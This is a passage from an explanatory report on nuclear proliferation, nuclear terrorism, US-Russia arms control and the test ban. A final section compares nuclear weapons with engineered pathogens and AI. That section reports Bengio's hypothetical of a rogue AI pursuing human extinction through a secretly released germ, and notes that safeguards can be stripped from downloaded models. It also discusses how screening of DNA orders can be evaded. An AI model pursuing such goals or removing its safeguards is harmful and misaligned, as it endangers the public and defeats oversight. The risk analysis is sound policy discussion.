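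The polls probably overstate how many people would support a real programme. The institute behind the July survey warned that its result didn't account for the costs or the diplomatic pressure. South Korea gets about 30 per cent of its electricity from reactors that run on imported fuel, and it could lose both the fuel and its ally if it built a bomb. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed* describes a poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed a South Korean bomb and 71 per cent supported defending the country against a North Korean invasion. But President Trump has ordered joint exercises cut back, and his administration has floated a partial troop withdrawal. American troop cuts prompted South Korea's secret programme in the 1970s.

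Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should pursue the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons. But most of the European debate is about closer cooperation with France and Britain or hosting American bombs, neither of which would create a tenth nuclear state.

### Could a group build one?

Treaties and threats do little to stop a terrorist group, so the obstacles have to be physical. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to learn how much of an obstacle designing a bomb was. It hired a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, and asked them to design one using only public information. They could describe a test they wanted, and experienced staff would tell them the likely result. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts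 thought would probably have worked.

The experiment suggests that secrecy about design is a weak protection, and it became weaker as more information was published. But the experiment tested little besides design. The physicists never had to obtain fissile material, make any parts or hide from the police, and the laboratory's answers saved them from some of their mistakes. Sociologists who interviewed weapon designers also found that much of the designers' skill came from practice and was hard to write down.

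Two groups are known to have tried hard to get a bomb. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had perhaps a billion dollars, trained scientists and followers in Russia. It looked into buying a warhead there and bought a sheep station in Western Australia, partly in the hope of mining uranium. It failed and turned to chemical weapons, killing 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s and was apparently cheated. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, neither of them a weapon designer. The American invasion of Afghanistan a few weeks later deprived him of the safe base that a long project would have needed.

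Both groups failed mainly for lack of fissile material. The IAEA's database of lost, stolen and smuggled material recorded more than 4,300 incidents from 1993 through 2024, of which about 350 involved trafficking or malicious use. Most incidents involved radioactive sources from medicine or industry, which can contaminate a street but can't produce a nuclear explosion. Only about a dozen involved highly enriched uranium. The two largest seizures, both in 1994, were just under 3 kilograms each, far short of the IAEA's yardstick for a bomb. These figures cover only what governments noticed and chose to report, so they can't rule out a successful theft.

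A thief can choose the worst-guarded store of nuclear material in the world. Most owners want their material to be safe, so helping the owners with the weakest security works well. From 1991 the United States paid for fences, locks and better tracking of nuclear material at former Soviet sites. It also helped other countries remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1992 to 22, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

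The UN Security Council filled a legal gap in April 2004, soon after Khan's confession, by adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution obliges every state, including those outside the NPT, to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to secure related materials and to control exports. It sets no detailed standard for what counts as secure, and the committee that monitors compliance can't punish anyone. It has mainly affected states that had no such laws and were willing to pass them with outside help.

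### Allison's forecast and Mueller's obstacles

In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. He pointed to poorly guarded Russian material, al-Qaeda's stated wish for a bomb and the ease of smuggling goods into the country. He thought governments could prevent such an attack by locking up all fissile material and producing no more.

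John Mueller, who also doubts that nuclear weapons kept the great powers at peace, answered with a list of about 20 obstacles. Terrorists would have to find an insider willing to sell, make sure the seller wasn't an undercover agent, move the material across borders, recruit skilled people who kept quiet, work for months without attracting attention, and deliver a bomb that worked. Because they must get past every one, the probabilities multiply:

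| Chance of passing each obstacle | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1 million |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |

Mueller thought even 50 per cent was generous to the terrorists. But the answer depends almost entirely on that guess and on how many obstacles one lists. In 2006 Matthew Bunn, a colleague of Allison's, divided the same problem into fewer, larger steps and got a 29 per cent chance per decade.

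Mueller's multiplication also treats all groups as equally able. If one group in a hundred were so skilled and well funded that it passed each obstacle 90 per cent of the time, and the rest had no chance, the average chance of success would be about 1 in 800. The realistic danger comes from the rare capable group, probably one with help from inside a government.

No such attack had happened by December 2026. If the risk had stayed at 50 per cent per decade since 2004, there would have been a 22 per cent chance of no attack by then, so the absence of one doesn't alone refute Allison. But it should move people towards Mueller's view. Someone who in 2004 thought the true risk was equally likely to be 50 per cent or 1 per cent per decade should now give the higher figure a probability of about 18 per cent.

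Allison can fairly reply that governments changed course, partly because of warnings like his. They improved security at many sites and destroyed al-Qaeda's base. But no terrorist group is known to have obtained even a tenth of the material for one bomb, which also supports Mueller. Iran's unverified stock of 60 per cent uranium is about 150 times as large as the biggest known seizure. If war or state collapse left it unguarded, the obstacle that stopped Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda would be much lower.

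## What have agreements between nuclear powers achieved?

Preventing more countries from getting nuclear weapons does not reduce existing arsenals. Since 1963 the nuclear powers, mainly the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), have made agreements about their own weapons. They limited the number of weapons, banned certain missiles and tests, and let each side check on the other, but both countries still have large arsenals. The last treaty that capped those arsenals expired on 5 February 2026.

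### What enemies can agree on

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends, limiting the damage if one breaks out, and spending less on preparing for it. Enemies can therefore gain from an agreement without giving up their weapons or trusting each other's intentions.

Caps on weapons help because planners who don't know what a rival is building tend to assume the worst. In the late 1950s American intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown only a handful of Soviet missiles.

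Bans help when a weapon gives either side a reason to strike first. If a missile in a silo carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all ten with two of its own, so the missile's owner may want to launch it early in a crisis. Inspections make cheating harder to hide, and regular meetings let officials explain an unusual military exercise before the other side reacts to it.

| Agreement | Main limit | Means of checking | What became of it |
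|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | None: a direct link between the two capitals | Not needed | Still in use |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Each country's own sensors | In force |
| SALT I, 1972 | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two sites with 100 interceptors each, later one site | Satellites | United States left in 2002 |
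| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, including at missile factories | Ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections and exchanges of data | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | No nuclear explosions anywhere | Worldwide network of sensors | Not in force |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year and exchanges of data | Expired in 2026 |

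### From the hotline to the first caps

During the Cuban missile crisis, diplomatic messages took hours to encode, send and translate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent his final reply over Moscow radio because that was quicker. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened the next summer. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because people are less likely to misunderstand a written message. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to explain why American warplanes were suddenly in the air over the Mediterranean.

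Negotiators in 1963 had hoped to ban all nuclear tests. But an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake, and they couldn't agree on how many yearly visits to suspicious sites to allow. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for banning tests wherever their own instruments could detect them. This greatly reduced fallout, but both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground. China, which didn't join, kept testing in the air until 1980.

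The SALT I agreement of 1972 also covered only what the two sides could check for themselves. Satellites could photograph a silo but couldn't show how many warheads were on the missile inside, so the agreement froze the number of launchers. Both countries put more warheads on each missile, and their strategic arsenals grew by thousands of warheads over the following decade without violating the freeze.

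The ABM Treaty, signed on the same day, was more successful. Both sides gave up nearly all missile defences, which removed one of the main reasons to add warheads.

### Letting the inspectors in

The INF Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could have reached targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, which was too little time to check a warning properly. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors from the other side watching. Inspectors also lived outside a missile factory in each country and checked what came through the gates. But the treaty let each country remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them.

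Inspection made it possible to limit warheads as well as launchers. New START, the most recent such treaty, let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons. Each government declared how many warheads every missile carried, and inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design.

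Suppose a government had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. Ten random checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and thirty checks over three years would have a 96 per cent chance. A government could cheat on one or two missiles with little risk of being caught, but it would gain almost nothing.

New START counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, though an American B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles. Independent analysts therefore estimate that Russia and the United States each have nearly 1,800 deployed warheads, although both were within the treaty's limit of 1,550 in their last published figures. Russia declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, and the United States declared 1,419, on 662 missiles and bombers, in its statement of March 2023.

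### Why are there fewer warheads?

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues write that the great majority of the reduction came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended, and they object to crediting it to recent arms control agreements, as officials often do.

The American stockpile fell from about 22,200 warheads in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994, but START I only took effect in December 1994. Many of the weapons removed were short-range ones that the treaty didn't cover. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw thousands of these, partly because he feared that the disintegrating Soviet Union would lose control of its own. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The two leaders did this without a treaty or inspections.

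New START did even less to reduce warhead numbers. When the treaty took effect in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already under the cap of 1,550. The United States declared 1,800 and had to take 250 out of deployment, equal to less than half a per cent of the worldwide fall in warheads since 1986. It could put those 250 in storage, since none of these treaties required anyone to dismantle a warhead.

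But the treaties may have contributed more than the dates suggest. Bush made his offer two months after signing START I, and both sides had begun planning cuts on the assumption that it would take effect. The INF inspections had also shown that Soviet officials would let Americans into military sites, which few people had expected in 1980. The end of the Cold War probably caused most of the reductions, but the treaties made it easier for each government to see that the other was making cuts, and harder for either to reverse its own.

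### How the limits ended

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect in June 2002. The next day Russia renounced START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over cheating. The United States said in 2014 that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also disliked that the treaty kept them from matching China, which had never joined and had many missiles in the range it banned. Russia has since built an intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia has fired the conventional version at Ukraine and stationed the missile in Belarus, according to Kristensen and Korda.

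New START began to fail well before it expired. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of Covid. They never resumed them because relations collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and both countries soon stopped exchanging data, though Russia said it would keep to the limits. By the time the treaty expired, inspectors had not checked compliance on site for almost six years. The treaty could not be extended again because it allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021.

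The president of the UN General Assembly said that strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). This is right only if limits on missile defences count. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes an earlier gap in the limits on offensive weapons, after SALT I expired and its successor, SALT II, never took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union informally kept to most of the SALT limits for years, so the lack of a treaty doesn't have to mean an immediate arms race.

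### Since February 2026

Before the treaty expired, Putin offered to keep its numerical limits for another year. The outcome of this offer is unclear. Lewis and Stein discussed a press report that American and Russian envoys had made a handshake agreement to observe the limits for six months. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that American officials have denied any such agreement and that Moscow says it never got a reply to Putin's offer. By late September neither country had visibly deployed extra warheads or launchers, and they had not begun to negotiate a replacement treaty.

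The lack of visible change is only mildly reassuring, because adding warheads to missiles that have room for them is much quicker than building new missiles, and outsiders may not notice. An American missile submarine now carries about 90 warheads on 20 missiles. The navy disabled four of the original 24 launch tubes on each submarine to comply with New START, and Lewis thinks it could easily reverse this. With 24 missiles and the maximum of eight warheads on each, one submarine would carry 192.

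For now, industrial problems may be restraining America and Russia more than diplomacy is, as both are struggling to build new missiles. Kristensen and Korda report that America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late, and most of its test flights have failed.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. In a declaration, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration was neither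 ambitious nor binding.

Some less prominent agreements are still working. The United States and Russia warn each other before they launch long-range missiles, and both staff risk reduction centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used this channel to assure the Kremlin that their forces were on alert for defensive reasons, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. These measures address false alarms directly and don't require either country to have fewer weapons.

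### Why China won't join

The American government wants any new treaty to include China, which had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. China has built about 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields since 2020. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

After the summit Trump said that China would catch up with the United States within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. That is very unlikely, because China would have to add about 310 warheads a year even if the American stockpile stayed at 3,700. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 in 2025, and at that pace catching up would take about 150 years. Even the Pentagon's forecast implies fewer than 100 a year, and the Pentagon reported that production had slowed in 2024, according to El Cronista's *China could top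 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

Some American officials think China is expanding its arsenal to match the United States or to intimidate its neighbours. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that Chinese leaders have always fitted their arsenal to their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and they stopped building once they could retaliate against Soviet cities. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary and feared that an American first strike combined with missile defences could disarm them. If Zhang is right, the size of China's arsenal will depend heavily on which missile defences and precise missiles the United States builds.

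The silos fit this explanation fairly well. An attacker who fired two warheads at each of 320 silos would use 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. But a force that can survive an attack can also be used to threaten others, so the silos don't prove what China wants.

Artificial intelligence has added to China's fears. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies found growing concern that AI would help American forces find and destroy China's missiles. The studies don't show that AI can already do this, but the fear alone may make China less willing to accept limits.

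China says it refuses because the United States and Russia have far more warheads and should cut theirs first. A compromise that froze arsenals at present numbers would make China's inferiority permanent, while an equal cap of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal. Inspections are also riskier for a country with few weapons, because a rival that learned where they were could destroy a larger share of them.

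The problem gets worse when more countries count. Some American strategists want enough weapons to match Russia and China together, and Russia wants the British and French arsenals counted alongside the American one. Let U, R and C be the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals and E the British and French ones combined. If Washington and Moscow both insisted on matching their opponents' total, the treaty would need

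U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U + E

Together these give 0 ≥ C + E, which is impossible unless China, Britain and France have no weapons. With present stockpiles, each round of matching would add 1,135 warheads to the American total. A treaty is possible only if at least one side accepts that it can deter its opponents without matching them. The logic of second-strike capability supports this position, which is nonetheless hard to defend in domestic politics.

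The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with smaller steps. China voluntarily notified the United States before its long-range missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, so it might agree to do so regularly. It might also accept New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because it would probably stay below that even with a missile in every launcher. But without inspections, such a promise could easily fail.

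### The dispute over testing

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Eight of them never have: the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. A ninth, Russia, ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that other countries would cheat undetected and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons.

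Countries have mostly behaved as if the test ban treaty were in force. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests after 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past thirty years, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in September 2017.

In October 2025 Trump wrote that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and the United States had conducted none by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020, which China denies.

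Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the evidence on the alleged Chinese test is inconclusive. The treaty's organisation runs a worldwide network that detects underground shocks, sound waves and radioactive traces in the air. It works better than its designers expected, but it may miss a very small nuclear explosion or be unable to tell one from an earthquake or ordinary explosives. Site inspections could settle some cases, but they can begin only once the treaty is in force. The United States, which accused China of the test, has helped to block these inspections by refusing to ratify the treaty.

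An older dispute shows how much access to test sites can help. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s American critics accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. They estimated yields from distant earthquake sensors, but the hard rock under the Soviet test site carried shocks better than the ground in Nevada. If this added 0.4 to the measured magnitude, and magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, a lawful 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 510 kilotons. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the US Senate approved the treaty in 1990.

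Kimball proposes similar visits and measurements at the American, Russian and Chinese sites without waiting for ratification. The United States is also trying to improve its sensors. The NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains US warheads, says the country set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to learn how to recognise small nuclear tests.

Renewed testing would probably hurt the United States. It has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so China would learn more from each further test. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and catch up. In November 2026 the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov repeated that Moscow would respond if anyone tested, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de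 pruebas nucleares*.

### Do treaties last only while they suit the powers?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only when it is hardly needed, because countries that might fight each other can't agree on limits that matter. Much of the record supports him. SALT I froze launchers but left both sides free to add warheads, which they wanted to do. Russia was below the New START cap before the treaty took effect. When the United States wanted missile defences, it left the treaty that banned them, and nobody could stop it. Most of these treaties let a party leave on three or six months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger.

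But hostile governments have made and kept some important agreements. President Nixon signed the 1972 treaties in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using. The United States and Russia continued to inspect each other's missile bases for six years after Russia seized Crimea. If Gray were entirely right, both relationships would have been too hostile for arms control.

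The best evidence that treaties prevented something worse comes from missile defence and testing. During the thirty years of the ABM Treaty, neither superpower built a nationwide missile defence, so neither needed extra warheads to overcome one. In 2018 Putin presented Russia's new nuclear-powered weapons as a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. He might have built some of them anyway, since they also bring prestige and work for Russian industry.

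The test ban seems to have restrained China in particular. China conducted its last test in July 1996, weeks before the treaty opened for signature, and Zhang finds that the warheads it is now adding draw on designs completed by then. The ban has therefore probably kept China from developing very different warheads, though not from making more of them. The United States and Russia had stopped testing before 1996, so the treaty explains less of their restraint.

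Gray's argument is better at explaining why the agreements ended than what they did while they lasted. They rarely made a government give up a weapon it badly wanted, but they let each government hold back from building more without fearing that the other was secretly getting ahead. That reassurance is now largely gone.

### A ban that the nuclear powers ignore

Many countries without nuclear weapons lost patience with this gradual approach. 122 of them voted in July 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, making, owning, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also obliges members to help victims and clean up contaminated land, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

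Supporters want the treaty to make owning nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier bans did for chemical weapons and landmines. They also think it unfair that a few states can endanger everyone else. If a war between Russia and the United States would starve people in Africa and South America, governments there have a reasonable claim to a say in the matter.

The treaty now has 75 members, but none of the nine nuclear states has joined, nor has any member of NATO. All nine nuclear states boycotted its first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The members set up a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and charities willing to help, but put off creating a trust fund for victims. They also called on the nuclear states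 to keep their weapons under human control and warned about the use of AI in command and early-warning systems.

Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign behind the treaty, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. She noted that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans and France had expanded compensation for test victims. Both steps may help people who have waited decades, but neither reduced the number of nuclear weapons.

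The danger comes from the states that own nuclear weapons, so promises from other states add little direct safety. The ban can work only indirectly, by changing what voters, banks and officials in nuclear states consider acceptable. Opinion surveys about nuclear use are not encouraging. Such pressure works better in democracies, so critics worry that it would weaken Western arsenals and leave the Russian, Chinese and North Korean ones untouched. So far the ban has had no visible effect on any arsenal.

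### What full compliance leaves in place

New START allowed Russia and the United States 1,550 deployed warheads each, three times as many as in the largest India–Pakistan famine scenario. If the higher soot estimates are right, either country could have devastated civilisation with the warheads the treaty allowed. The cap did not cover the thousands of warheads that the two countries keep in storage.

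The United States and Russia would have to cut their treaty limit by 94 per cent and destroy every warhead in storage to get down to 100 each, the number in the smallest famine scenario. China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan would then have larger arsenals, so they would have to join the agreement too. Small arsenals are also easier to destroy in a first strike, unless they are on submarines.

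Verification would also become much harder as arsenals shrank. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads on missiles, but no treaty has let them search a country for hidden warheads. Hiding 50 warheads would add 3 per cent to an arsenal of 1,550 but would double an arsenal of 50.

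## Does the nuclear model fit engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence?

People now invoke nuclear weapons most often when arguing about who should have powerful artificial intelligence. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some companies keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others publish them so that anyone with suitable computers can run, copy and change the model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has asked, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" Yoshua Bengio quotes this question in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* to argue that not everyone should own the most powerful systems.

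### Will good AI stop bad AI?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks AI is a contest that the majority can win. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he argues that if only one person had a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) for hacking, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he argues, their systems would find and repair the weaknesses, and everyone would be safer than today. The police and the army would also have more computing power than criminals, and so would get more from the same models. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others talk about.

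Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that good AIs would take down badly behaved ones, much as the police deal with criminals. His latest statements put more weight on freedom. In a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said people greatly overstate the danger of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons. He is more afraid that a handful of American and Chinese companies will filter everyone's information. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that he compared the United States' decision to block foreigners from using two models from the AI company Anthropic to banning the printing press.

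LeCun also said in the UN speech that today's language models are inventive only in coding and mathematics. That offers some reassurance about bioweapons but very little about hacking, which mostly takes coding skill.

Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* gives two replies to the idea that good AIs will win because there are more good people. First, an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI behaves well. Second, a majority of good AIs helps only if defenders can answer an attack in time. Attackers will choose a method that favours them, such as a first strike that leaves nobody able to respond. His main example is a germ developed in secret and released all at once, before defenders have a cure. Human attackers have mostly avoided such weapons because the germ could infect their own side, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI whose goal was to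 eliminate humanity.

Bengio's FAQ includes a formula that helps locate the disagreement. A is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. B is the chance that someone then deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal, C the chance that someone makes it dangerous by mistake, and D the chance that existing defences protect us anyway. The risk of catastrophe is roughly

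A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D)

If A is 50 per cent and B and C are 20 per cent each, raising D from 50 to 99 per cent cuts the risk from 9 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Zuckerberg could therefore accept everything Bengio says about bad actors and still be optimistic, as long as D is high. But D may differ greatly between kinds of attack, and a determined attacker will use a germ if defences are excellent against hackers but poor against germs.

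Bengio accepts that many safe AIs of similar ability would help against a rogue one, but he worries more that one system will suddenly get far ahead of the rest. Zuckerberg's essay concedes much the same point. He writes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. At that rate, a system running on 1 per cent of the world's computers would outmatch the other 99 per cent. His answer is that companies like Meta must own enough computers to keep up with self-improving systems while still giving most of their capacity to ordinary users. That works only if nobody develops such a system much earlier than everyone else.

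Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take a position between the two camps in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it otherwise. They warn that widely available AI systems that can do the work of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders.

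### Seven features compared

Whether nuclear weapons are a good model depends on which of their features matter for the argument.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one use enough? | No, it takes an arsenal or a war | Possibly | Not with today's systems; possibly with one that escapes control |
| Does the harm spread by itself? | Only through soot, fallout and retaliation | Yes, by infection | Sometimes, because software can copy itself |
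| Who can get it? | Nine states | Skilled biologists with a laboratory | Few can train the best models; anyone can download a published one |
| Is there a scarce input? | Fissile material | Made-to-order DNA, to some extent | Advanced chips for training, much less for use |
| Can others identify and deter the attacker? | Usually, if it is a state | Often not | Often not |
| Can defence catch up? | Not against a large arsenal | Yes, but it takes months | Probably for software, if people install repairs |
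| How large are the civilian benefits? | Moderate, and fairly easy to separate from weapons | Large | Very large, and hard to separate from misuse |

The claim that one actor can ruin everyone fits engineered pathogens better than nuclear weapons, because one release might be enough. But the nuclear approach to control suits pathogens much less well than it suits nuclear weapons, because making a pathogen requires no material as scarce as plutonium. AI is harder to place, since it could be a tool for hackers, an assistant to someone making a pathogen, or an actor with its own goals.

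### One release, and then a race

Unlike a bomb, a pathogen multiplies on its own. If each infected person infected three others five days later and nobody intervened, the 20th round of infections, after 100 days, would alone include 3²⁰ people, or about 3.5 billion.

Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another. It is also much harder to make a germ that spreads easily, kills most of its victims and evades existing immunity than one that does only one of these. Nobody is known to have made such a germ, so the "bio-doom" scenario remains hypothetical.

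Once a germ is loose, the efforts of careful people do add up. If each case would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once more than two thirds (1 − 1/3) of people are immune, and every vaccinated person brings that closer. The majority's resources therefore matter much more than they do against a missile attack, if help arrives in time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months later, when the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Governments have since set a goal of 100 days, which would still be too late in the example above. Masks, clean indoor air and stockpiled protective equipment could help sooner, because they work against many germs and people can prepare them in advance.

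Zuckerberg wants faster approval of new treatments for this reason. He also says society should adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. Casey Newton objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that this doesn't work for a harm nobody gets to learn from, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. His objection is strong for a germ that kills billions, but public health already handles smaller outbreaks much as Zuckerberg proposes.

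### What an attacker still has to get hold of

In 2017 Canadian scientists revealed that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Many DNA suppliers check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but no worldwide rule requires them to. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the checking software often failed to recognise them. The team then worked with suppliers on an update that caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. If each order has an independent 3 per cent chance of passing the check, someone who places 25 orders has about an even chance of getting at least one. Checking works much better if the police investigate the buyer after the first refused order.

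The evidence is mixed on how much a lack of skill still prevents people from making biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that failed to get a nuclear bomb, also sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993. It used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, 153 people with little laboratory experience practised techniques needed to make a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. This is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but models have improved greatly since then. AI may also help experts more than beginners. In September 2025 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These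 viruses are no danger to people, but the work shows that AI can now design working viruses in addition to explaining known methods.

Zuckerberg thinks governments can control dangerous physical materials more easily than the spread of knowledge. He therefore wants a system for biology rather like the nuclear one, which restricts uranium more tightly than knowledge of physics. This would be difficult because laboratories and drug companies everywhere use synthetic DNA, while very few businesses need highly enriched uranium.

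AI has a better candidate for a scarce input, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Bengio discusses chips that would run only code approved by an authority that rival countries had chosen together. But once a model exists, anyone who obtains its weights can easily copy them, which is impossible with plutonium. Running or modifying the model also takes far fewer chips than training it did.

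Publishing the weights also can't be undone. A company can repair a model that it runs on its own computers, or cut off a user, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio warned in April that users can strip the safeguards out of downloaded models. He doesn't think their lag of roughly six months behind the leading models reduces the risk much. He had earlier accepted that publishing weights probably did more good than harm while models were weak, because it let independent researchers study them.

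### What hacking has shown so far

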